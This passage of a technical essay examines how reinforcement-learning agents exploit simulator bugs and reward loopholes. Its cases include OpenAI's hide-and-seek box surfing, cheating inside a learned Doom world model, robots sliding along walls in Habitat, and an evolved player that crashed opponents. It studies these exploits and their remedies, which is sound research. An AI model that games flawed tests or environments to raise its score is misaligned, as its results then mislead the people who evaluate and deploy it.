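| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start | |
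| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million | 6 billion |
| Seekers bring ramps to the forts and jump in | 100 million | 24 billion |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million | 26 billion |
| Seekers surf on boxes | 380 million | 91 billion |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort | 458 million | 110 billion |

These counts are rough. Quanta Magazine puts the start of box surfing at almost 390 million episodes. For locking the ramps, Baker and colleagues give 110 million episodes in their timeline and 132.3 million in a test of training speed. They don't explain the difference, but the first figure might mark when the behaviour started and the second when it was well established.

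The researchers expected the ramp defence to be the last stage. If they had stopped training at 300 million episodes, nearly three times as many as the agents needed to reach that stage, they would have seen no sign that surfing was possible.

### A push with nothing to push against

The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp. A surfing seeker drags an unlocked box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then grabs the box and pushes itself towards the fort, and the box moves with it. The seeker jumps inside when it reaches the fort.

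A person standing on a crate can't travel this way. Their feet push the crate backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards, so the two forces cancel. In OpenAI's environment, the movement action applies a force directly to the agent, whether or not it is touching the ground, and nothing receives the opposite force. An agent of mass m holding a box of mass M therefore accelerates at

a = (F − R) / (m + M),

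where F is the force of the movement action and R is the friction between the moving box and the floor. The agent can surf whenever F is large enough to overcome R.

This shortcut makes no difference when an agent walks on the floor, because the floor wouldn't move even if the simulator included the agent's backward push on it. The shortcut causes errors only when the agent stands on something that can slide, such as a box.

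*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, calls surfing a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues list it among inaccuracies in the design of the environment, separately from inaccuracies in the physics simulation. Their description is more precise because, as far as the published accounts show, MuJoCo correctly computed the motion from the force it received, and the fault was in OpenAI's rule for turning an action into a force.

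Surfing still counts as an implementation bug because it is impossible under real physics, like the self-collisions that lifted Sims's jumpers. But calculating the motion more exactly wouldn't remove it. OpenAI would have had to ignore the movement action when an agent was off the floor, or apply the opposite force to whatever the agent was standing on.

One could also argue that there was no error, since a sphere with a small thruster could surf within the rules. That would make the environment consistent, but the researchers hadn't intended surfing, and Quanta Magazine quotes Bowen Baker, who led the work, as saying they hadn't expected it.

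### How the hiders made surfing worthwhile

An agent could have surfed in the first episode, but it would have gained little. If the seekers first see a hider after t of the 144 scored steps and keep it in view, each seeker's return is (144 − t) − t = 144 − 2t. If they never see a hider, it is −144.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the seekers need 20 steps to catch sight of a hider by chasing, 60 by bringing a ramp to a fort and 90 by surfing. The table shows the seekers' return against hiders at different stages, ignoring any hiders that the seekers glimpse on the way.

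| What the hiders do | Chase | Bring a ramp | Surf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run away without a fort | 104 | 24 | −36 |
| Build a fort and leave the ramps free | −144 | 24 | −36 |
| Build a fort and lock the ramps far away | −144 | −144 | −36 |
| Build a fort and lock the ramps and boxes | −144 | −144 | −144 |

When seekers routinely bring ramps, surfing scores 60 less than their usual return, so training discourages it. Once the hiders lock the ramps away, the seekers lose that easier way in, and surfing scores 108 more than usual, even though the rules and the reward haven't changed.

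The second row complicates this explanation. Surfing would also have helped the seekers between about 25 million and 100 million episodes, when the hiders had forts and the seekers had no way in. But a seeker has to climb a ramp before it can surf, and the seekers hadn't yet learned to climb. Once they had, taking the ramp straight to the fort was quicker than surfing. Competition therefore probably contributed in two ways. The forts gave the seekers a reason to learn climbing, and the ramp defence then left surfing as the best remaining use of that skill.

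This still doesn't explain most of the delay. The hiders were locking the ramps by 110 million episodes, and surfing took another 270 million. It probably took that long because the seeker has to drag, climb, jump, grab and steer in sequence within 144 steps. Baker and colleagues similarly note that in tool use generally, only a very specific set of actions raises the reward.

A single success at surfing would also have had little effect on training. OpenAI's program collected experience in a buffer of 320,000 chunks, each ten steps long. One agent's record of a full episode filled 24 of those chunks, less than 0.01% of the buffer. The seekers probably had to discover surfing by chance many times before it became common.

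The seekers may have learned to surf sooner because they shared a network with the hiders, who had long practice at dragging boxes. When the researchers gave each agent its own network, all six stages still appeared, but training took more episodes.

Locking the boxes only partly protected the hiders from surfing. Their average reward kept falling after they learned to do it, and Baker and colleagues think this is because small teams often ran out of time. A lone hider may have to deal with nine boxes and two ramps in 96 preparation steps, which leaves fewer than nine steps for each object, even if it spends none building the fort. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

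### Running away, lost ramps and flying seekers

OpenAI listed three other surprising behaviours alongside surfing, as the technology news site Packt Hub reported in 2019. Some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, some pushed the ramps out of the arena, and some seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air. OpenAI gave no episode counts for any of these.

The endless running was possible because, according to Dharna and colleagues, the floor in early versions had no boundary. They report that hiders ran backwards while holding up a wall to block the seekers' view, and that this strategy always won. OpenAI wrote that the behaviour appeared only in rare cases. Both accounts can be true if few training runs found the strategy but hiders always won in those that did. Hiding behind a portable wall breaks no law of physics, so this was a reward loophole.

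The researchers added walls and a penalty of 10 points for leaving an 18-metre square. OpenAI randomized whether the arena had outer walls, so in some games only the penalty discouraged the agents from leaving. This is a simpler explanation for the penalty than the one Dharna and colleagues suppose, that it was a backup in case the agents got past the walls.

The published description is unclear about whether an agent was penalized once or at every step outside the square. A single penalty would have been little deterrent, because a hider that stayed out of sight for all 144 steps would still have finished with 134 points. If the penalty applied at every step, a hider would have lost a net 9 points for each step outside, even while hidden.

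The vanishing ramps were a true physics error. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner of the arena at the right angle would pass through the wall. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, also reports that ramps went through the outer walls at certain angles. OpenAI attributed this to MuJoCo's contact physics without giving details. Possibly the ramp overlapped the wall and the engine pushed it out on the wrong side. Cheney's soft robots exploited the same kind of overlap.

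This exploit would also have prevented surfing, since a seeker can't get onto a box without a ramp. Locking the ramps inside the arena was a weaker defence, because the seekers could still climb them.

In the remaining exploit, seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the correct angle and flew upwards. OpenAI announced this on 17 September 2019 in a thread about agents that "break our simulated physics", and The Sociable reproduced the post. Any ramp turns some forward speed into upward speed, so part of the launch may have been realistic. OpenAI didn't explain how much of the launch came from an error.

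### Seekers shut in a corner

Baker and colleagues also tried a variant in which the seekers scored by collecting food and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Three hiders had 100 steps to prepare while two seekers stood frozen. The hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

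The hiders needed about 70 billion samples of training to find this reward loophole.

A small penalty delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. In the version above, the hiders lost a point for standing close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, they found the exploit after 35 billion samples. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, they took 140 billion samples to find a more awkward form of it, in which they stayed near the middle and used a long box as a pole to push the seekers.

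### What training needed besides episodes

With OpenAI's standard settings, the agents reached the ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, which took 34 hours. At that rate, 380 million episodes would take about four days. This fits Baker's statement to Benson that nearly 500 million games took five days, with about 4,000 running at once.

The batch size, or the amount of experience used in each small update, also mattered. The standard batch had 64,000 chunks of ten steps. Halving it to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes needed for the ramp defence, although training took longer because it needed more updates. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, the agents did not learn the ramp defence. Baker and colleagues write that these runs "never converged", while OpenAI's post says they didn't reach the stage "in the allotted number of episodes". The second wording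 is safer because a longer run might have succeeded.

A smaller batch makes each update noisier but doesn't reduce the number of episodes the agents play. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a batch of 8,000 has about 2.8 times the noise of a batch of 64,000. This noise may obscure the few chunks in which an agent does something new and useful. Whatever the cause, the agents' progress depended on batch size as well as on the number of episodes. The researchers measured the effect of batch size only up to the ramp defence, so its effect on surfing is unknown.

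The researchers also changed the critic, a second network that predicts future reward and helps judge actions during training. The standard critic received information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent. When the critic was restricted to the agent's own view, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps.

Other settings varied the arena. The results below come from tests with the same batch size.

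| Teams | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 per side | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 per side | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 per side | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 per side | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 per side | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 per side | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
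| 1 per side | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomization helps the later stages emerge, but the table supports a narrower claim. With random walls, fixing the team size and the boxes made no difference, and every setting that lost stages had no walls. The researchers didn't compare random walls with fixed ones in this test, so walls may help simply because a hider who uses one as the side of a fort needs fewer boxes.

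The sequence of strategies can also stop early. In two of the settings where it stopped after two stages, the hiders ran away, carrying boxes as shields. If hiders don't build a fort, seekers have little reason to climb a ramp, so hiders have no reason to lock the ramps.

The sequence ended differently in a simpler arena called the quadrant, which has one room with fixed walls, one ramp and two boxes. After the seekers began using the ramp, the hiders pulled it into the room and blocked the doors with the boxes. Training ended with this defence, because the seekers had no ramp from which to mount a box.

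### What three runs can show

The main results come from three independent runs, each with a different random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. Baker and colleagues plot the runs separately but give only one episode count per stage, so their timeline doesn't show how much the runs differed in when they reached each stage.

If all three runs learned to surf, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a run learning it is 29% to 100%. That rules out a very rare accident, but half of such runs could still fail to learn it. The other experiments add some support, because all six stages, including surfing, also appeared with one agent per side, with seven boxes of fixed shapes, and with separate networks for each agent. So surfing appeared in at least four settings, although all of them used OpenAI's code and the same rule for movement.

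Three runs provide much weaker evidence about timing. The paper doesn't give the episode at which each run began to surf, and even if it did, there would be a 25% chance that the true median lay outside the range of the three. The figure of 380 million suggests that surfing needed hundreds of millions of episodes under these settings, but it shouldn't be treated as a property of the exploit.

The order of the stages is more certain, because most of it follows from how the game works. A ramp doesn't help seekers until hiders have built a fort, and locking ramps doesn't help hiders until seekers start climbing them.

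### Later versions of the game

No independent group appears to have published a reproduction of box surfing. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) repeats the first four stages in a quadrant arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The hiders again finish by pulling the ramp inside or by locking it far from the room. This confirms the early part of the sequence with a different training method, but it is a poor test of surfing because the hiders need the only box to block the door.

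Computing speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) reports a version of OpenAI's environment that runs at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 91 billion steps would take about 13 hours, not counting the time to train the network. Such a version would allow surfing only if it copied OpenAI's movement rule, and it might not reproduce MuJoCo's contact errors.

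The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), had a pretrained AI model play both roles, with one hider and one seeker. The model saw only computer-generated images from each player's position and moved by writing short Python programs. After every five games, it reviewed them and added lessons to a written playbook for each role. The hiders used panels to build a shelter by the fourth round, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth, after at most 50 games.

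Chi and colleagues compare these figures with OpenAI's 25 million and 100 million episodes, but warn against treating the ratio as a measure of relative efficiency. OpenAI's agents started with random parameters, while the pretrained model had already learned what ramps and walls are for in pretraining. The result also comes from one recorded run.

They report no box surfing. Fifty games may be too few for it to appear, and the hiders may never have played in a way that made it useful to the seekers. Prior knowledge of how real boxes behave, which OpenAI's agents lacked, could also make a model less likely to try this exploit, because a person can't ride a real box by pulling on it.

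## What happens to exploits when the simulator is made more or less accurate

OpenAI didn't report any hide-and-seek runs with a corrected movement rule, so it is unclear what the seekers would have done if they couldn't surf on boxes. Other researchers have varied a simulator's accuracy or compared simulated scores with real ones. Their results show how much of a score came from the simulator's errors, though most of the experiments are small.

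### A Doom level imitated by a neural network

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy inside a learned imitation of Take Cover, a level of the video game Doom. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs, and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the level.

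1. A random policy played 10,000 episodes of the real game, and the researchers recorded them.
2. They trained a network to compress each screen image into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a second network, the world model, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies, given the chosen action and what came before.
4. An evolution strategy trained a small policy, the controller, entirely inside the world model. Each generation had 64 candidates, which the program scored by their average over 16 episodes.
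5. The researchers tested the controller in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found two tricks that don't work in the real game. It found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing a single fireball in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way.

The world model had learned only from recordings of random play, which lasts about 210 steps on average. A controller that survived much longer probably reached situations that the recordings hardly covered. The controller also had access to the world model's internal memory, which supplied 1,024 of its 1,088 inputs. The other 64 described the current screen. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to letting a player see the internal state of the game engine.

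An exploit in a learned imitation can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code, as Sims could do with his collision code. Dharna and colleagues write that the agent optimizes against "the quirks of a neural network". The exploit otherwise resembles those that use implementation bugs, because a perfect imitation would remove it.

### How randomness reduced the cheating

The world model predicts probabilities for what comes next, then picks one outcome at random using those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, τ, adjusts the probabilities before the pick, and τ = 1 leaves them unchanged. Raising τ makes unlikely outcomes more common, and lowering it makes them rarer.

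Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
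| Random policy | n/a | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored nearly perfectly in the imitation but did no better than random play in the real game. Temperature (τ) usually works by raising each outcome's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a monster has a 1% chance of firing at each step when τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 the chance falls to about one in 10,000, or less than one shot per full episode. At τ = 0.1 the monster effectively never fires. The chance rises to 1.8% at τ = 1.15 and 2.8% at τ = 1.3.

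Ha and Schmidhuber confirm that at τ = 0.1 the monsters don't shoot, whatever the controller does. The top row therefore shows a broken simulator more than an exploit. If every candidate survives to the end, they all get the same score, so selection can't favor the better ones, and the resulting controller can be as bad as a random one.

Extinguishing fireballs, by contrast, depends on the controller's movements. Randomness also makes this exploit less reliable, because the controller has to steer the world model into a state where the fireball disappears, and each random draw may move the model out of that state.

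Too much randomness makes learning harder. Fireballs swerve unpredictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so dodging well gives a candidate less of an advantage. Ha and Schmidhuber write that the agent may then be unable to learn anything, but this didn't happen at any setting they tested. At τ = 1.30, the controller still averaged 753 steps in the real game, just enough to solve the level, and its scores had a quarter of the spread they had at τ = 1.15.

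The best controller scored higher in the real game than in the imitation, because the extra randomness had made the imitation harder than the game. Choosing its temperature, 1.15, required tests in the real game, since scores in the imitation fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom.

### Robots that couldn't slide along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) studied an exploit in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. When a simulated robot drives into a wall, it slides along it. Many simulators and games allow this sliding because it makes movement smooth for human players. The study's real robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, stops when its bumper touches something.

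The researchers trained nine agents to drive to a given point, for 500 million steps each. They learned to cut corners by driving into obstacles and sliding around them. This could raise their score, called SPL, which for a successful trip equals the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if the line went through a wall, so an agent could appear to take a route shorter than the shortest possible one.

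To measure the effect, the researchers scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts and built a simulated copy. Each agent made the same 15 trips three times in the real room and three times in the copy. The real trips took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute. The researchers calculated the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

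| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reality, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Correlation with reality, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average SPL in the simulated room | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The agents' average SPL in the real room was 0.57. With sliding on, nearly all of them reached the goal almost every time in the simulation, so the simulated success rate could hardly distinguish good agents from bad ones.

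Kadian and colleagues changed only the simulator used for testing and did not retrain the agents, so the table shows how much sliding distorted the measurements. It is less clear whether training with sliding produces worse robots. The three agents trained with it averaged 0.61 in the real room, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. The six, unlike the three, were also trained with simulated motor noise, and one of them had the highest score in the real room (0.74). Still, the averages don't fit the researchers' statement that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world.

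Tests in a larger collection of scanned buildings give better evidence that agents learned to rely on sliding. Turning sliding off reduced the average score by 44% for agents trained with it and by 28% for agents trained without it. The latter had presumably benefited from sliding too, because sliding past an obstacle takes less time than getting stuck on it.

The researchers found the best setting by testing 11 levels of motor noise with sliding turned on and off. The best noise level was zero, even though the noise model came from measurements of this kind of robot. Adding a feature that seems realistic therefore doesn't always make a simulator more predictive.

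A simulator can also rank policies badly even when no policy exploits it. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) used the same correlation measure for robot hands and arms. The correlation between simulated and real performance was −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to match the real experiments. The policies on the real robots had learned from real demonstrations, so they could not have learned a simulator exploit.

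### Why the best simulated policy is overrated

Kadian and colleagues tried 22 settings, used nine agents to choose the best setting, and reported the improvement on the same nine agents. Some of that improvement may be luck, because the top scorer in a noisy comparison tends to look better than it is. The same thing happens when an algorithm chooses a policy by its score in a simulator.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimization bias. Let ξ be the settings of a simulator, such as friction and mass, drawn at random from some distribution. Let J(θ) be the average return of policy θ over all possible settings, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over n sampled ones. For any fixed policy θ′, the best score in the sample is at least as high as the score of θ′, so

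E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ′)] = J(θ′).

This holds for every θ′, including the policy that is truly best, and therefore

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ).

The bias is the left side minus the right side.

Suppose a robot's floor is either grippy or slippery, with equal probability. A fast policy scores 100 on the grippy floor and 20 on the slippery one, an average of 60. A careful policy scores 70 on both, so it is the better choice. A designer who tests on one floor chosen at random will pick the fast policy half the time, with an apparent score of 100, and the careful policy the other half, with a score of 70. The apparent score will average 85, but the chosen policy will average only 65 across both floors.

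| Simulators sampled | Expected score of the winner in the sample | Bias | True average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 15 | 65 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 1.6 | 68.3 |

The overrating here comes entirely from the selection, since both simulated floors are accurate and the sample is fair. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias never grows with more samples, but it can take many samples to disappear. In their example, a person has to adjust a catapult for the lowest possible flight without knowing whether it is on Mars or Venus, and the bias is still about 0.9 metres after 30 samples.

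The formula compares the sample with the average over all the simulators, not with the real world. If every simulator lets robots slide along walls, J(θ) includes the points earned by sliding, even with an infinite sample.

### Training across randomized simulators

The usual remedy is domain randomization, or training on many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses, delays and so on. A trick that works at only one value of friction then fails in most episodes, so it loses its advantage. The idea is older than deep learning. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Nick Jakobi proposed in 1997 that controllers evolved to work reliably in noisy simulations would transfer to reality however inaccurate the simulations were.

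Muratore and colleagues tested randomization on two real machines, a tilting plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator using the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they succeeded in only two ball trials, out of 40 per policy, and in no pole trials. Policies trained on randomized simulators worked in most cases.

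Their algorithm also estimates how much a policy has overfitted to the simulators it was trained on. It trains a candidate on one set of simulators and several rivals on other sets, then measures how far each rival outperforms the candidate in the rival's own simulators. If the gap is too large, it draws more simulators and trains a new candidate. The final policy comes with an approximate guarantee that it loses no more than a chosen amount, but only in simulators from the same distribution.

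Randomization can't remove an error that all the randomized versions of a simulator share. In hide-and-seek, for example, every randomized arena had the same movement rule, so the seekers could still surf on boxes.

Training on many versions of a simulator can also reduce performance under ordinary conditions, because one policy has to cope with all of them. Muratore and colleagues saw this with a rival method that concentrates on the hardest simulators, whose policies did better with low friction, for example, but worse at the normal settings. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves a more favourable result for long tasks. If the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, the loss compared with the best policy for the real system grows more slowly than the length of the task.

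Designers still have to decide how widely to vary each setting. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) chooses the ranges automatically by running policies on the real robot and adjusting the ranges according to the returns. This can correct a poor initial guess, but it requires the real trials that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Fast physics engines and contact errors

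Many robotics researchers now train policies on graphics processors, which can simulate many robots in parallel. *SKooP* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, describes Isaac Gym as a simulator that gives up some physical accuracy for this speed, and uses MuJoCo as a more accurate check. During training, the researchers randomized friction, pushes and added mass but left the motors' rotor inertia at Isaac Gym's default of zero, which they report causes failure in MuJoCo. Their main MuJoCo tests used a default inertia of 0.005 kg m², and none failed, but the policy still followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym.

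Comparing two simulators doesn't always show which is right. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), the same policy made a robot swing from side to side in Isaac Gym and let its feet slip in MuJoCo. Increasing MuJoCo's resistance to slipping reduced the drift, but the researchers attribute the improvement to unrealistic grip. Choosing the setting with the lowest error would therefore have made the simulator less realistic.

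These cases show policies that depend on a simulator's settings, which is weaker evidence than a demonstrated exploit. Errors in simulating contact can also make a successful policy look like a failure. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that correctly places a can in a basket. The PhysX engine then calculates that the can is inside the basket wall, although the two did not overlap one step earlier. It throws the can out, and the test records a failure. The paper evaluated more than ten robot-control models and found that such errors were frequent.

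The overlap resembles the one that pushed Cheney's soft robots along the ground, but here it lowers the score. A policy trained in this engine would be rewarded for placing objects in ways that avoid the error, which might not be the best way to place a real can. The researchers' tool detects the problem by replaying an episode exactly and then rerunning it with one simulation setting changed. Researchers could use the same test on a suspected exploit, since a score that depends on a contact error should drop when the error is gone.

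### How accurate a learned world model has to be

Roboticists now commonly train policies inside learned world models, often ones that predict video. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls model exploitation the characteristic failure of using such models to improve a policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that better accuracy alone seldom removes the possibility of exploits. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. When policies can vary continuously, any model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as the real world does must reverse at least one pair. Its errors can't be limited to scoring two policies as tied when one is really better. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which all policies score the same. The result also holds among policies that are close to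 the best.

The reversals can be small, however, and the paper calculates how far ahead a policy can plan before they might exceed a chosen size ε. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The longest safe horizon is

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

where the horizon means 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ. With ε = 1 and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far takes a model 100 times as accurate.

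Because δ is the worst-case error, a model that is nearly always right can still have no useful guarantee. If it wrongly predicts that an agent can pass through a single wall in a maze, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε. But the theorem doesn't imply that training will find the reversed pair. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in a task where a two-part pendulum swings upright. The paper suggests that the policy probably wasn't exploiting the model, because it looked only a short way ahead and planned again after every step. The test covered only 30 episodes of one task, so the result may not hold more widely.

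Other methods also keep imagined episodes short. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends starting them from real states and checking the final policy in the physical world. WoVR, a method the survey describes, starts them from selected key frames and updates the world model along with the policy. World-VLA-Loop similarly retrains its world model on what the updated policy does because, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed such a loop, in which the agent returns to the real game to collect new data.

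If collecting more data is too expensive or dangerous, people may be able to spot a world model's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a world model in which an agent goes through a maze wall and reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven. A person asked which path is better might choose the impossible one, but would probably reject it if asked which path is more realistic. The method uses answers about realism to correct the world model, and collects these answers mostly for places where several versions of the model disagree.

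With 1,600 answers, the method raised the accuracy of predictions in 10 by 10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while asking about random places raised it to 93.2%. The answers came from a program that knew the correct maze, whereas people would make mistakes. The experiment also didn't measure how often a policy trained in the model still tried to go through walls.

### A circuit that depended on one chip

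In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit without using a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes loading candidates onto a real chip with reprogrammable connections and measuring how well each one distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), evolution produced a working circuit after thousands of generations, and the circuit used no clock and no components outside the chip.

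The circuit occupied a 10 by 10 block of cells, many of which were unnecessary. Some of the others had no connected path to the working part of the circuit, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. These cells presumably affected the circuit through physical properties of the chip that a designer would normally ignore. In a simulator of the chip's logic, an unconnected cell would have no influence, so a search using that simulator could not have favored this design.

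Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, and he had deliberately let evolution ignore the conventions of circuit design, so it wasn't an exploit in the same sense as sliding through a wall. But the fitness function didn't require the circuit to work anywhere else. McDaniel (2007) lists the effects of temperature and of moving the circuit among the results in lecture slides on the experiment.

Measuring fitness on a real chip avoids simulator errors, but it tests only one chip in one laboratory's conditions. In Muratore and colleagues' terms, this resembles training on a single simulator. Thompson could have made dependence on that chip less likely by testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, but this would have multiplied the number of physical tests in every generation.

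## Search volume, reward density and simulator fidelity compared across the cases

Few of the experiments above varied one factor while holding the others fixed. The table below compares the cases. Entries marked * give the settings of the published experiment, which may differ from those of the run that found the exploit.

| Case | Search spent | Reward spacing | Kind of flaw | When found | In how many runs | What removed it |
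|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners circling | not reported | points at every target | reward loophole | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Boat-race gridworld | about 10,000 episodes per run | reward at every step | reward loophole | by the end of training | not reported (both algorithms) | not reported |
| Sims's falling towers | up to 30,000 creatures* | score rises with height | reward loophole | not reported | not reported | letting creatures settle before scoring |
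| Sims's twitching swimmers | up to 30,000 creatures* | score rises with speed of twitch | bug | not reported | not reported | a better integration method |
| Sims's self-colliding jumpers | up to 30,000 creatures* | no gain before the collision | bug | not reported | not reported | a patch to the collision code |
| Cheney's soft robots | not reported | score rises as cells disappear | bug | not reported | not reported | damping, a larger minimum size, new time steps |
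| Feldt's aircraft brake | up to 200,000 programs per run* | near-perfect score from one faulty calculation | bug | almost at once | not reported | a repair to the simulator |
| NERO wall climbing | not reported | not reported | bug | not reported | "repeatedly", no count | a repair to the game engine |
| Krčah's standing towers | not reported | score rises with height | reward loophole | not reported | some, no count | a new score, which rewarded somersaults |
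| Q\*bert blinking pyramid | roughly one to a few million episodes | frequent points until the level ends | bug | after the earlier save point | 1 of 3 | not reported |
| Montezuma's returning key | 50 billion frames | rare, shortened by resets | probably a feature | not reported | the one successful run | not reported |
| Montezuma's treasure room | 1.2 billion frames per run | rare, shortened by saved states | bug | not reported | 51 of the 57 that finished the level | discarding the routes that used it |
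| Box surfing | 458 million episodes to the last stage | no gain before reaching the fort | bug | about 380 million episodes | 3 runs, not reported separately | hiders locking the boxes, in part |
| Imitation of Doom | not reported | reward for each step survived | error in a learned simulator | not reported | not reported | added randomness, in part |
| Sliding along walls | 500 million steps per agent | not reported | simulator simplification | not reported | not reported | turning sliding off |

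Only four of the 15 rows include any information about timing, and only the box surfing row gives a count. Any test of what determines the timing therefore rests on very little data.

### Search volume limits what a run can find

Search volume alone doesn't determine when exploits appear, since the number of trials needed differs widely between cases. One generation of Feldt's experiment simulated 25,000 landings. If the exploit was already there in the first generation, the hide-and-seek seekers needed about 15,000 times as many episodes to start surfing.

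More search doesn't always find another exploit. Feldt's 80 runs, apparently all after the repair, tested up to 16 million programs without producing another suspiciously perfect score.

Search volume limits how rare an exploit a run is likely to find. Within that limit, discovery depends on the chance that a single episode hits the exploit, and that chance differs enormously between flaws.

Researchers rarely measure p, but one robot experiment suggests what determines it. Lehman and colleagues recount how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small physical robots that had to drive to a light. A well-known design steers smoothly towards the light, but many of the evolved robots spun towards it in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large part of the space of possible connections produced spinning, while few combinations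 had the delicate balance needed for smooth steering. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and it coped better with differences between robots. But the same reasoning applies to exploits, because a search is likely to find first whatever behaviour a large share of its candidates already produce.

### Reward spacing orders the dated cases somewhat better

Exploits that raise the score a little from the start should appear early. The table contains several, since a slightly taller tower or a slightly faster twitch already scores better than its neighbours, but nobody published when any of them appeared. The earliest dated exploit, Feldt's, is the opposite kind, because a program gained nothing until it triggered the fault.

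Counting the things that must go right before an exploit earns any reward works better. Feldt's programs needed one faulty calculation at the right moment, and the gridworld boat needed a step back and a step forward. The Q\*bert network had to finish a level, probably with Coily in a particular place, and then pause before moving. The seekers had to drag a box, climb a ramp, jump, grab the box and steer it. This order matches the known dates, though it isn't clear from them which of the first two cases came first. A random ordering would match one time in 12, and anyone making the count today already knows the dates, so the match is only weak evidence.

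An anecdote from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin fits the same pattern. Students' programs competed at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player encoded its moves in a way that let it name extremely distant squares, and it learned to open with one. Its opponents enlarged their copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The exploit needed only one move, which was available at the start of every game. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many generations the player took to find it.

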